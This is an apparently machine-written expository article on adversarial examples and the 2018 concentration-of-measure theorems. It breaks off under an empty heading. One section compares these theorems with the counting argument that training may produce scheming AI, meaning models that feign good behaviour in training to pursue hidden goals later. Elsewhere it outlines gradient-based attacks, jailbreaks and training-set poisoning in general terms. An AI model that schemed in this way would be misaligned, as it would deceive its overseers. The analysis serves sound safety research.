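# Concentration of measure and adversarial examples, compared with counting arguments about AI goals

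## Adversarial examples, volume arguments and counting arguments

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, a photograph and its altered copy can look identical to a person, while the classifier names a different object in each. A group of theorems from 2018 explains this vulnerability through the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In many such spaces, any set that is not vanishingly small lies close to almost every point. If the inputs a classifier gets wrong form such a set, then almost every input it gets right has a misclassified input close by.

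AI safety also has an argument based on the size of a set. Far more bad goals than good ones are compatible with performing well in training, so, according to the argument, an AI system that performs well will probably have bad goals. The theorems about images have proofs, though researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour of real classifiers they explain. The argument about goals has no proof, and its critics hold that it provides no evidence. The similarity between the two raises the question of whether the geometry used for images could also support the argument about goals.

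### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function that gives every point in this cube a label, which divides the cube into regions, one per label. The vast majority of the points look like television static to a person, and the classifier labels these too.

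A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. Calling it small requires a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single size. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one number, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is straight-line distance. Researchers also count how many pixels changed (ℓ0). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance an attacker may move the image in the chosen norm. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 per pixel as the typical limit. An attacker who changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by that much moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while the cube of possible images has a diagonal of about 55.

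The budget is a proxy for whether the changed picture looks the same to a person. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack, so the field settled on a small norm for the change as a rough guarantee that the picture still shows a cat. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, text prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, have no comparable bound, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was. The geometric arguments therefore concern images far more than text.

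The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues worked out which direction of change in each of the image's numbers would make the network's answer worse, and moved every number by 0.007 in that direction. The network labelled the changed image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image file.

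They argue that such a tiny step is enough because its effects add up across inputs. Suppose part of a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified. Perturbations aimed at a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left none correctly classified.

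### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Here x is the original input, x′ the perturbed one, h the classifier and c the true labelling. Every definition of an adversarial example requires x′ to lie within the budget and h(x′) to be wrong in some way. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers compared h(x′) with three different things.

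| Definition | Condition | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier's answer changed | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the new input | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original's true label | Yes |

The definitions coincide if the classifier was right about x and the true label is the same for every x′ within the budget, because h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes to photographs. Practitioners therefore rarely need to choose between the definitions.

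For data other than photographs, the two definitions can give very different distances. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits that output 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule has two bits on its list and the learned rule has twenty. In a typical string, about ten of those twenty bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about ten bits to change the learned rule's output. Causing an error takes far fewer flips, because setting the true rule's two bits to 1 makes the correct answer 1, while the learned rule still outputs 0 because other bits on its list are 0. By their formulas, the average distance to an adversarial example is about ten flips under the prediction-change definition and at most three under the error-region definition.

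The choice also determines which classifiers a theorem can cover. A theorem about the error region does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi and colleagues compare the classifier's answer on x′ with the class that x came from, so their results also cover perfect classifiers. However, x′ may have crossed a true class boundary, in which case the classifier's new answer is correct.

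### Measure, expansion and concentration

A measure μ gives each set of points a size. Here μ(A) is usually the probability that an input falls in the set A. The error set E contains every input the classifier labels wrongly, and μ(E) is simply its error rate. The ε-expansion of a set A is A together with everything within distance ε of it:

A(ε) = {x : d(x, y) ≤ ε for some y in A}.

Under the error-region definition, an attacker with budget ε succeeds on exactly those inputs that lie in E(ε). The share of inputs open to attack is therefore μ(E(ε)), which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, call the adversarial risk. How quickly this risk rises with ε depends on how fast the error region grows when it is expanded. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*,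 describe the puzzle as why the average distance from an input to E is small even though μ(E) is tiny.

Concentration of measure is the property that makes this possible. Take every set that holds at least half the probability, expand it by ε, and look at how much remains uncovered. The worst case is the concentration function,

α(ε) = sup {1 − μ(A(ε)) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2},

where "sup" picks out the largest remainder any such set can leave. A space is concentrated if α(ε) falls to almost nothing while ε is still small compared with the width of the space.

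Coin tosses illustrate concentration of measure. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, and the distance between two sequences is the number of tosses on which they differ. About half of all sequences have at most 5,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so only about one sequence in 700 has more than 5,150. Every other sequence can be brought to 5,000 heads or fewer by changing at most 150 tosses, or 1.5% of the total. With 100 tosses, covering the same share of sequences would require changing up to 15% of the tosses.

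Smaller sets behave similarly. Roughly 1% of sequences have 5,117 heads or more, and a typical sequence is about 117 changes away from having that many. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size grow least when expanded, implies that no other 1% of sequences can be farther from a typical sequence. For sequences like these, the slowest-growing sets are balls, meaning all sequences within some distance of a given one, and the sequences with at least 5,117 heads are a ball around "all heads". Diochnos and colleagues use this to show that changing about 1.17√n of an input's n bits (117 for n = 10,000) is enough to raise the error of any classifier from 1% to 50%, whatever its design. Gilmer and colleagues had already proved a similar result for points on a sphere.

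The same reasoning applies to a classifier's regions as well as its errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises earlier theorems showing that when a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few sets of non-negligible size, most points are close to a point in a different set. The true labels also divide the space, so if the inputs as a whole come from a concentrated space and the true classes are sizeable, most inputs must be close to one that really belongs to another class. Photographs do not seem to be like that, since a faint change to a photograph of a panda never produces a photograph of a gibbon. This is some reason to doubt that photographs as a whole are concentrated at the sizes of change attackers use.

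Shafahi and colleagues use "concentrated" both for concentration of measure and for image classes whose probability lies mostly in a small region. "Localized" is a clearer name for the second property, which tends to protect a classifier from adversarial examples, whereas concentration of measure exposes it to them.

### From the first reports to the theorems

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning; spammers were getting past filters by 2004. Adversarial examples in the modern sense date from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues named them. They found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and many of these examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. The explanation that many small changes to an input add up to a large effect on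 the output followed in 2014.

The geometric theorems appeared in 2018, from Gilmer and colleagues in January, Shafahi and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues in September, and Diochnos and colleagues in October. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as a problem that is still largely unsolved and whose causes are not fully understood. *T-VSS* (2026) reports that current vision-language models are also highly vulnerable.

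### The counting argument about goals

The most discussed version of the counting argument comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. If a model is rewarded in training for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must value the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because almost any long-range goal might give it a reason to behave well in training. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods, and a version of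 this argument accounts for a fair part of that estimate. Belrose and Pope reject the inference outright in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

The counting argument resembles the volume argument. In both, someone defines a set of bad things (inputs the classifier gets wrong, goals that lead to scheming), shows that the set is large enough by some standard, and concludes that trouble is normal. Neither argument depends on what is inside the particular network. The vocabulary overlaps too, since Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "count" is a loose term for a measure.

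### Proof, prediction and explanation

Whether the volume argument succeeded depends on whether it is judged as a proof, a prediction, or an explanation of what happens in real systems, since an argument can succeed as one of these without succeeding as the others.

The least controversial difference is that the 2018 results on adversarial examples are proved. Their conclusions follow from their assumptions, so experiments can only show that the assumptions fail for images. Diochnos and colleagues said that the bounds proved up to then did not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. The counting argument has no comparable theorem behind it, and Carlsmith calls the form of it that moves him "unprincipled and informal".

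Adversarial examples had been known for about four years when the first of these theorems appeared, so their existence is a weak test of the theory. Better tests use quantities that nobody had built into the argument, such as how the necessary perturbation shrinks as the number of dimensions rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran such a test by attacking classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions. The perturbation needed for a fixed success rate shrank steadily as resolution rose, which is the direction the theorems suggest.

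The same study also gives evidence against the theorems as an explanation of why classifiers are vulnerable. As resolution rose, the image classes shrank into an exponentially small part of the space, which undercuts the assumption that most of the proofs rely on. The study concludes that high-dimensional geometry may not be enough on its own to explain the vulnerability. The account that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014 also implies that more dimensions make attacks easier, but it doesn't rely on concentration of measure, so the trend with resolution doesn't show which account is right.

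## Why a rare error lies close to almost every point on a sphere

The volume argument is easiest to follow in detail on a sphere, where distances and probabilities have simple formulas. In *Adversarial Spheres*, the first version of their paper on high-dimensional geometry, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial classification task from two spheres. On these spheres, it takes a few lines to calculate how far a typical point should be from a classifier's nearest mistake. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, because there is no known formula for their distribution.

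### The two spheres

Each input is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Half the time the point comes from a sphere of radius 1, and otherwise from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Every position on a sphere is equally likely. The task is to tell which sphere the point came from, and comparing its distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer. The radius of 1.3 was a fairly arbitrary choice, and the main experiments used 500 dimensions.

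The classes are 0.3 apart in any number of dimensions. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere doesn't change its true label, so the three definitions of an adversarial example coincide for every point the classifier gets right.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The first coordinate, x₁, of a random point on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. The standard deviation of x₁ is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.045 in 500 and 0.01 in 10,000.

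The shape of the distribution also changes with the dimension n. *Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks* (2026) gives the exact density of a coordinate at u, which is proportional to (1 − u²)^((n−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every value of the coordinate from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 500 dimensions the exponent is 248.5, and the density at u = 0.2 is about 1/25,000 of the density at zero. For large n the curve is almost identical to a normal curve with variance 1/n.

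*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains why each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere nearly follows a normal curve. One way to pick such a point is to draw n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, treat them as a vector, and divide it by its length. The squared length is a sum of n independent terms, so it varies little relative to its average of n. In 500 dimensions, the length is about 22.4, give or take 3%. Dividing by a length that stays close to √n leaves each coordinate nearly normal. Mathematicians call the limiting result the Maxwell-Poincaré-Borel lemma, which *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector* (2025) states for any fixed number of coordinates at once.

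If x₁ measures height, the points with x₁ = 0 form the sphere's equator. In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator, although heights run from −1 to 1. The choice of axis was arbitrary, so the same is true of the equator for any other axis.

It follows that two random points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre. If one is the north pole, the other is almost certainly close to the equator, about √2 (1.41) away. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) made this folklore result precise in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, including for the closest pair in a large sample.

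### The error set farthest from everything else

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which Gilmer and colleagues take from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. The inequality states that at every distance ε, a cap has the smallest expansion (the set of points within ε of it) of any set with its measure. The average distance to a set is the share of points outside its expansion, integrated over all ε, so the set with the smallest expansion at every ε is also the farthest away on average.

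The next step is to find where a cap of a given measure begins. Let the cap consist of all points with x₁ greater than some height t. Since x₁ is about normal with standard deviation 1/√n, the share of points above t is about 1 − Φ(t√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this share equal to the error rate μ(E) gives

t ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves the same formula, with a correction that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator.

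A point outside the cap reaches it fastest by moving straight north. Near the equator the sphere is almost vertical, so the length of this path is about t − x₁. Random points are as likely to start below the equator as above it, and the x₁ terms cancel in the average. (Points already inside the cap count as distance zero, which changes the result by a fraction of a percent here.) The average distance from a random point to the nearest error, d(E), is therefore at most about

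Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

In three dimensions, a cap of errors covering 1% of the sphere reaches only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and a typical point is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share reaches 84 degrees from the pole, which is 6 degrees short of the equator, and most of the sphere lies near the equator. On a sphere of radius 1, a typical point is therefore about 0.10 from the cap in 500 dimensions and 0.023 in 10,000.

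The bound grows very slowly as a classifier improves. This table gives the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error:

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.060 |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by a factor of ten million, but the distance grows by a factor of only 2.6. Each equal step in distance needs the error rate to fall by a larger factor than the step before.

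The bound holds for any classifier with the given error rate. It assumes the points are uniformly distributed on a sphere, but other theorems give similar results for cubes and some other spaces.

### Errors that random testing misses

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

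Twenty million random samples had not hit an error, but an attack found some. It started from a random point and moved it step by step in whichever direction made the network's answer worse, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its own sphere. On average, the attack reached an error after moving the point a distance of 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so errors were much closer to a typical point than another random point would be.

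The theorem is consistent with the distance of 0.18 but doesn't predict it. No errors turned up in 10 million points on the inner sphere, so the error rate there is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 10 million. A cap covering that fraction of the sphere would be about 0.22 away on average. The errors the attack found were somewhat closer, which would be expected if they were more spread out than a cap. If the true error rate was much lower, a considerably larger distance would also have been consistent with the theorem.

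A network can look perfect on a flat slice through the centre of the spheres and still have errors nearby. On a slice in two random directions, the boundary between the network's two answers was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Almost no random slice would come near those directions, so the misclassified region has almost no volume.

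The adversarial examples in this experiment were on the spheres, with exactly the same probability density as the points the network got right. They do not fit a hypothesis popular at the time, which several proposed defences relied on, that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the surface that real data occupy. The network also made errors between the spheres, and these were closer, at an average distance of 0.08 from the inner sphere. A perfect boundary at radius 1.15 would have been 0.15 away.

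In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to produce a network with no visible errors. As the number of dimensions fell, the attacks stopped finding errors at roughly 100 to 60 dimensions, so high dimension does seem to matter for these networks.

### Trained networks compared with the bound

The theorem limits how far away errors can be, but real networks could still do much worse, with errors scattered so that some lie far closer to every point than a cap would. To find out whether they do, Gilmer and colleagues needed networks that made enough mistakes to measure by random sampling.

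They used three designs: the network described above, a simpler "quadratic" network, and a larger one with eight layers and more than 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from 100,000 random points and its average distance to an error by attacking 100 points. For all three designs, the average distances were close to those for a cap with the same error rate. A few networks appeared to exceed the bound, which is impossible. This was probably because the estimates were noisy and the attacks sometimes missed the nearest error.

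This is stronger evidence than the bound alone. At the error rates the researchers could measure, the networks were about as robust as any classifier with that many errors could be, so changing their design without reducing the error rate would have barely improved their robustness. On this task, the error rate and the geometry together account for nearly all the vulnerability. The same group's test on handwritten digits gave a different result.

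It is less clear why training arranges errors so favourably. For the quadratic network, part of the explanation is that its errors on the inner sphere are the points that lie outside an ellipsoid, which usually form a single connected region. The large network has no such simple description, but it showed nearly the same trade-off.

### Wrong coefficients that give right answers

The quadratic network is simple enough to analyse completely. It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, squares the results, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. After a suitable rotation of the input, which makes no difference on a sphere, the network answers "inner" whenever

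a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + aₙzₙ² < 1.

The z's are the rotated coordinates, and the a's are coefficients that depend on the trained weights.

On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the coefficients. If no coefficient is above 1, the average can't be above 1, and the network classifies every point on the inner sphere correctly. If any coefficient is above 1, the network gets the point at the end of that axis wrong. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so by the same reasoning every coefficient must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network makes no errors on either sphere exactly when all its coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

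Random points are a weak test of this condition because a typical point spreads its squared length over all 500 coordinates. The sum is therefore close to the plain average of the coefficients, and errors in individual coefficients mostly cancel.

Suppose half of the 500 coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4. All of them are outside the permitted range. But their average is 0.8, so a typical point gives a sum of about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network answers correctly in both cases.

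Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate of such a network with a normal approximation. They write a random inner point as a vector of standard normal numbers u₁, …, uₙ divided by its length. The network is wrong when the sum of (aᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is above zero. This sum has mean Σ(aᵢ − 1) and variance 2Σ(aᵢ − 1)². With the coefficients above, the mean is −100 and the standard deviation is about 14, so an error requires the sum to be about seven standard deviations above its mean. The estimated error rate on the inner sphere is therefore below one in a trillion. They can't be sure how accurate the approximation is for such rare events, though it matched the measured error rates where errors were common enough to count.

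An attacker can move a typical inner point a short distance to an error that random testing would practically never find. Such a point has half of its squared length in the coordinates whose coefficient is 1.2. Rotating the point 15 degrees in the right direction raises that share to three quarters, which brings the sum to 1 and changes the network's answer. This moves the point by about 0.26, while random points are about 1.41 apart.

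Real training produced networks of this kind. The quadratic network, trained on a fixed set of a million points in 500 dimensions (100,000 in a figure caption), made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. Its estimated error rate was about 10⁻¹¹, yet 394 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range.

Training can even introduce errors into a network that starts with none. The researchers set all the coefficients to permitted values and continued training. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose rapidly, and within 1,000 steps the attack found adversarial examples again. Because the loss measures the network's confidence in the right answers, averaged over the data, it can keep falling while training creates errors, as long as those errors are rare enough.

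A network can also be too small to classify every point correctly and still show no errors in tests. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most half of the directions. Its coefficients for the rest are zero, so it must misclassify some points on the outer sphere. Yet after training, its estimated error rates were about 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network may therefore have to be much larger to make no errors than to make very few.

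Nearby errors may still be hard to find for an attacker who doesn't know the network's weights. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) considered an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers. They argue that, for quadratic networks on the spheres, the number of queries this attacker needs to do even half as well as someone who knows the network completely is at least proportional to the dimension. The attacks in the sphere experiments had full access to the network.

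### Removing the remaining errors

With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the quadratic network in 500 dimensions learned a perfect solution. All of its coefficients ended up between 0.59 and 1, so an attacker could find no errors on either sphere. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to classifiers with a nonzero error rate. Gilmer and colleagues write that their result reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they still make a few errors.

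A perfect classifier on this task can also resist attacks that leave the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that the rule with a threshold at 1.15 has no adversarial examples within a budget of 0.15. This is possible because each sphere is concentrated on its own, but the two together are not. The inner sphere holds half the probability, but expanding it by less than 0.3 does not reach the outer one.

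A learning method can come close to this without being told the rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that links every pair of training points closer than a chosen distance, which for these two radii is about 1.49. In high dimensions, two inner points are almost always about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. The inner points therefore all link to one another, and the outer points stay isolated. A new point can be classified by checking whether it links to the cluster, and moving it by up to about 0.04 almost never changes the result. Nearest-neighbour classification fails here because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer ones.

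The method of Garg and colleagues avoids the bound because its error rate, though not zero, shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the error rate is e^(−cn) for some constant c, then Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator. The errors can then stay at a fixed distance however many dimensions there are. Above some exponentially small rate, errors must again lie close to much of the data. In their analysis of the quadratic network, Głuch and Urbanke show that an error rate above 2^(−cn), for a suitable constant c, puts at least a fifth of the data within 0.1 of an error.

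In 10,000 dimensions, an imperfect classifier needs an error rate of roughly one in 10⁵⁰ or less to keep the average distance from a point to the nearest error at 0.15. No random test could confirm a rate that low, so even a flawless result on billions of test points would not show that a classifier on these spheres was robust. Showing that would require analyzing the rule itself, as with the threshold at 1.15 or the coefficients of the quadratic network.

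## Theorems that hold for every classifier

The bound for the two spheres assumes that the points are uniformly distributed and that the classifier makes some errors. Several other theorems from 2018 relax one or both of these assumptions. They hold for every classifier, whatever its design or training, but each depends on its own assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

### Classes spread over a sphere

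Shafahi and colleagues let each class have its own distribution on the sphere of radius 1. Let V be the peak density of a class divided by the uniform density. V is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the sphere, and larger if it is concentrated in some places. The theorem applies to any class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Only one label can cover more than half, so this excludes at most one class.

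The proof starts from the set of points that the classifier labels as anything other than c. This set covers at least half of the sphere, so by the isoperimetric inequality its ε-expansion is at least as large as that of a half sphere. An expanded half sphere misses at most a share √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the whole. The points outside the expansion are the only safe ones, because they have the label c and no point within ε has a different label. The class is nowhere more than V times as dense as the uniform distribution, so the probability that a random member is safe is at most V times this share. With probability at least

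1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

a random member of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label.

In 500 dimensions with ε = 0.2, at most 3 in 100,000 members of an evenly spread class are safe. For a class with V = 1,000, the limit is 2.9%. The proof measures distance along the surface, but the result also holds for straight-line distance, which is never longer.

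This theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no errors, because the target of the attack is every other label, which always covers at least half of the sphere. In the bound of Gilmer and colleagues, the target was the error set, which could be small or empty.

### Images in a cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are points in a cube, where the shape that grows least when expanded by ε depends on both its volume and ε. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from normally distributed points, for which the slowest-growing sets are known to be half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. If a set A has probability Φ(a) under a standard normal distribution, its ε-expansion has probability at least Φ(a + ε).

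Applying Φ to each coordinate of a normally distributed point gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length. A step of ε in the cube therefore corresponds to a step of at least 2.5ε among the normal points. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points within ε of it fill at least a fraction Φ(√(2π) ε) of the cube, which is more than 1 − e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

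The rest of the argument is the same as on the sphere. Let U be the peak density of a class, where 1 is the density of the uniform distribution on the cube. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random member is misclassified or has a differently labelled point within Euclidean distance ε. The theorem as originally printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a typo and that the proof gives π.

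With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it determines how small a distance of 1 is. In the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 images, the diagonal is about 55 and two random points are typically about 23 apart.

U = 1 is an extreme case, because the class then covers the whole cube evenly. A classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube therefore misclassifies at least half of the class without any attack. Accurate classification requires a larger U. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube and a classifier gets them all right, U is at least 10, and the guarantee at ε = 1 drops to about 93%. Raising ε to 1.2 brings it back to 98.6%.

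The theorem is much weaker for the max norm. The formula is the same, but an attack is only interesting if ε is well below 1, and at the usual limit of 8/255 the lower bound on the probability is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A better proof would not help much, because some classifiers can only be fooled by much larger changes. For example, if a classifier only checks whether the first number in the image is above ½, changing its answer requires moving that number by 0.25 on average, about eight times the usual limit, however many other numbers the image has.

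Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for attacks that change only a few numbers but may change them completely. The bound is 1 − 2U e^(−k²/n), where k is how many of the n numbers the attacker may change. With U = 10 and n = 3,072, the bound reaches 99% when the attacker may change 153 numbers, or 5% of the image.

### Any concentrated space

Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument depends only on the concentration function α(ε), the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered after expanding a set of measure at least ½ by ε. The argument therefore isn't limited to spheres or cubes. Their theorem uses the error-region definition of an adversarial example.

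Suppose the error rate is greater than α(b₁) for some distance b₁. Then expanding the error set by b₁ covers more than half of the space. If it didn't, the uncovered points would have measure at least ½, and expanding them by b₁ would leave out at most α(b₁) of the space. That is less than the error rate, so the expansion would have to include an error. But every uncovered point is more than b₁ from every error, which is a contradiction. Since the expanded error set covers more than half of the space, expanding it by a further b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂).

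Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof works for any "bad" set of inputs, not just errors. The theorem applies to spheres, balls, cubes, normal distributions and random orderings of a list, if the distance between two orderings is the number of items in different positions.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, use a version of the concentration function that starts from any error rate p instead of ½:

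h(p, ε) = inf {μ(A(ε)) : μ(A) ≥ p},

where "inf" picks out the smallest expansion that any such set can have. A classifier with error rate p has an adversarial risk of at least h(p, ε). The difference 1 − h(p, ε) is the intrinsic robustness, the best robustness the data allow any classifier with at least that error rate.

For standard normal inputs, h(p, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε). At an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so a budget of 2.33 raises the risk to at least 50%, and 4.65 raises it to at least 99%. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has a length of about 55, so changing inputs by about 8% of that length is enough to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 99% to at most 1%.

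The two-step proof gives the same 4.65 if the exact concentration function is known, but often only an estimate is available. With the common estimate α(b) ≤ e^(−b²/2), for example, the required budget rises to 6.1. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept looser bounds like this to cover many more spaces.

In one large family of such spaces, the parts of each input are independent, and distance is the number of parts that differ. If all 3,072 numbers in an image were independent, changing 169 of them would be enough to raise any classifier's error from 1% to 99%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, so this case has little bearing on photographs.

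Independence is a more natural assumption for training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat a training set of m independently drawn examples as one point, and define the distance between two training sets as the number of examples on which they differ. Suppose a deterministic learning method has a 1% chance of producing a classifier with some bad property. An attacker who sees the whole training set can raise this chance to 99% by replacing at most √(m ln 10,000) examples, or about 680 out of 50,000. Every replacement has a correct label. The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist but gives no efficient way to find them.

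### Images made by a generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator, usually a neural network, produces each image from a code, which is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

Each label then corresponds to a region of codes. If no label covers more than half of the probability, the inequality for normal distributions puts most codes close to a code with a different label. The generator turns that short step between codes into a step of limited length between images. The share of images that have a differently labelled image within distance η is at least

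1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on d. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a distance of 2 is 20% of an image's length for codes of 100 numbers and 2% for codes of 10,000 numbers. The number of pixels doesn't matter, so the guarantee is weak even for a high-resolution picture if it is made from a short code.

The theorem also gives a possible explanation for why the same perturbation often works on different networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images and no label is too common, a single perturbation within η changes both classifiers' outputs for at least the share of images given above, minus 2δ. For δ = 2% and η = 3L, the bound is about 95% of images.

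These attacks only use images that the generator could have produced. An attacker without that restriction may need a smaller change, but Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify a classifier so that this advantage is at most a factor of two. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then labels that image.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, using codes of 100 numbers. They estimated that at least a quarter of the images must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length. The most robust network they tested was far less robust than this limit allows. For a quarter of the images, a change of 0.8% was enough to fool it when the attacker had to stay within the generator's images, and 0.2% without that restriction. Part of the gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's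 smoothness, since in code space the limit was only about four times the measured distance. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) also found a large gap, using a separate generating function for each class. It concluded that the inevitability claimed by Fawzi and colleagues does not apply to real image distributions.

### Concentration within each class

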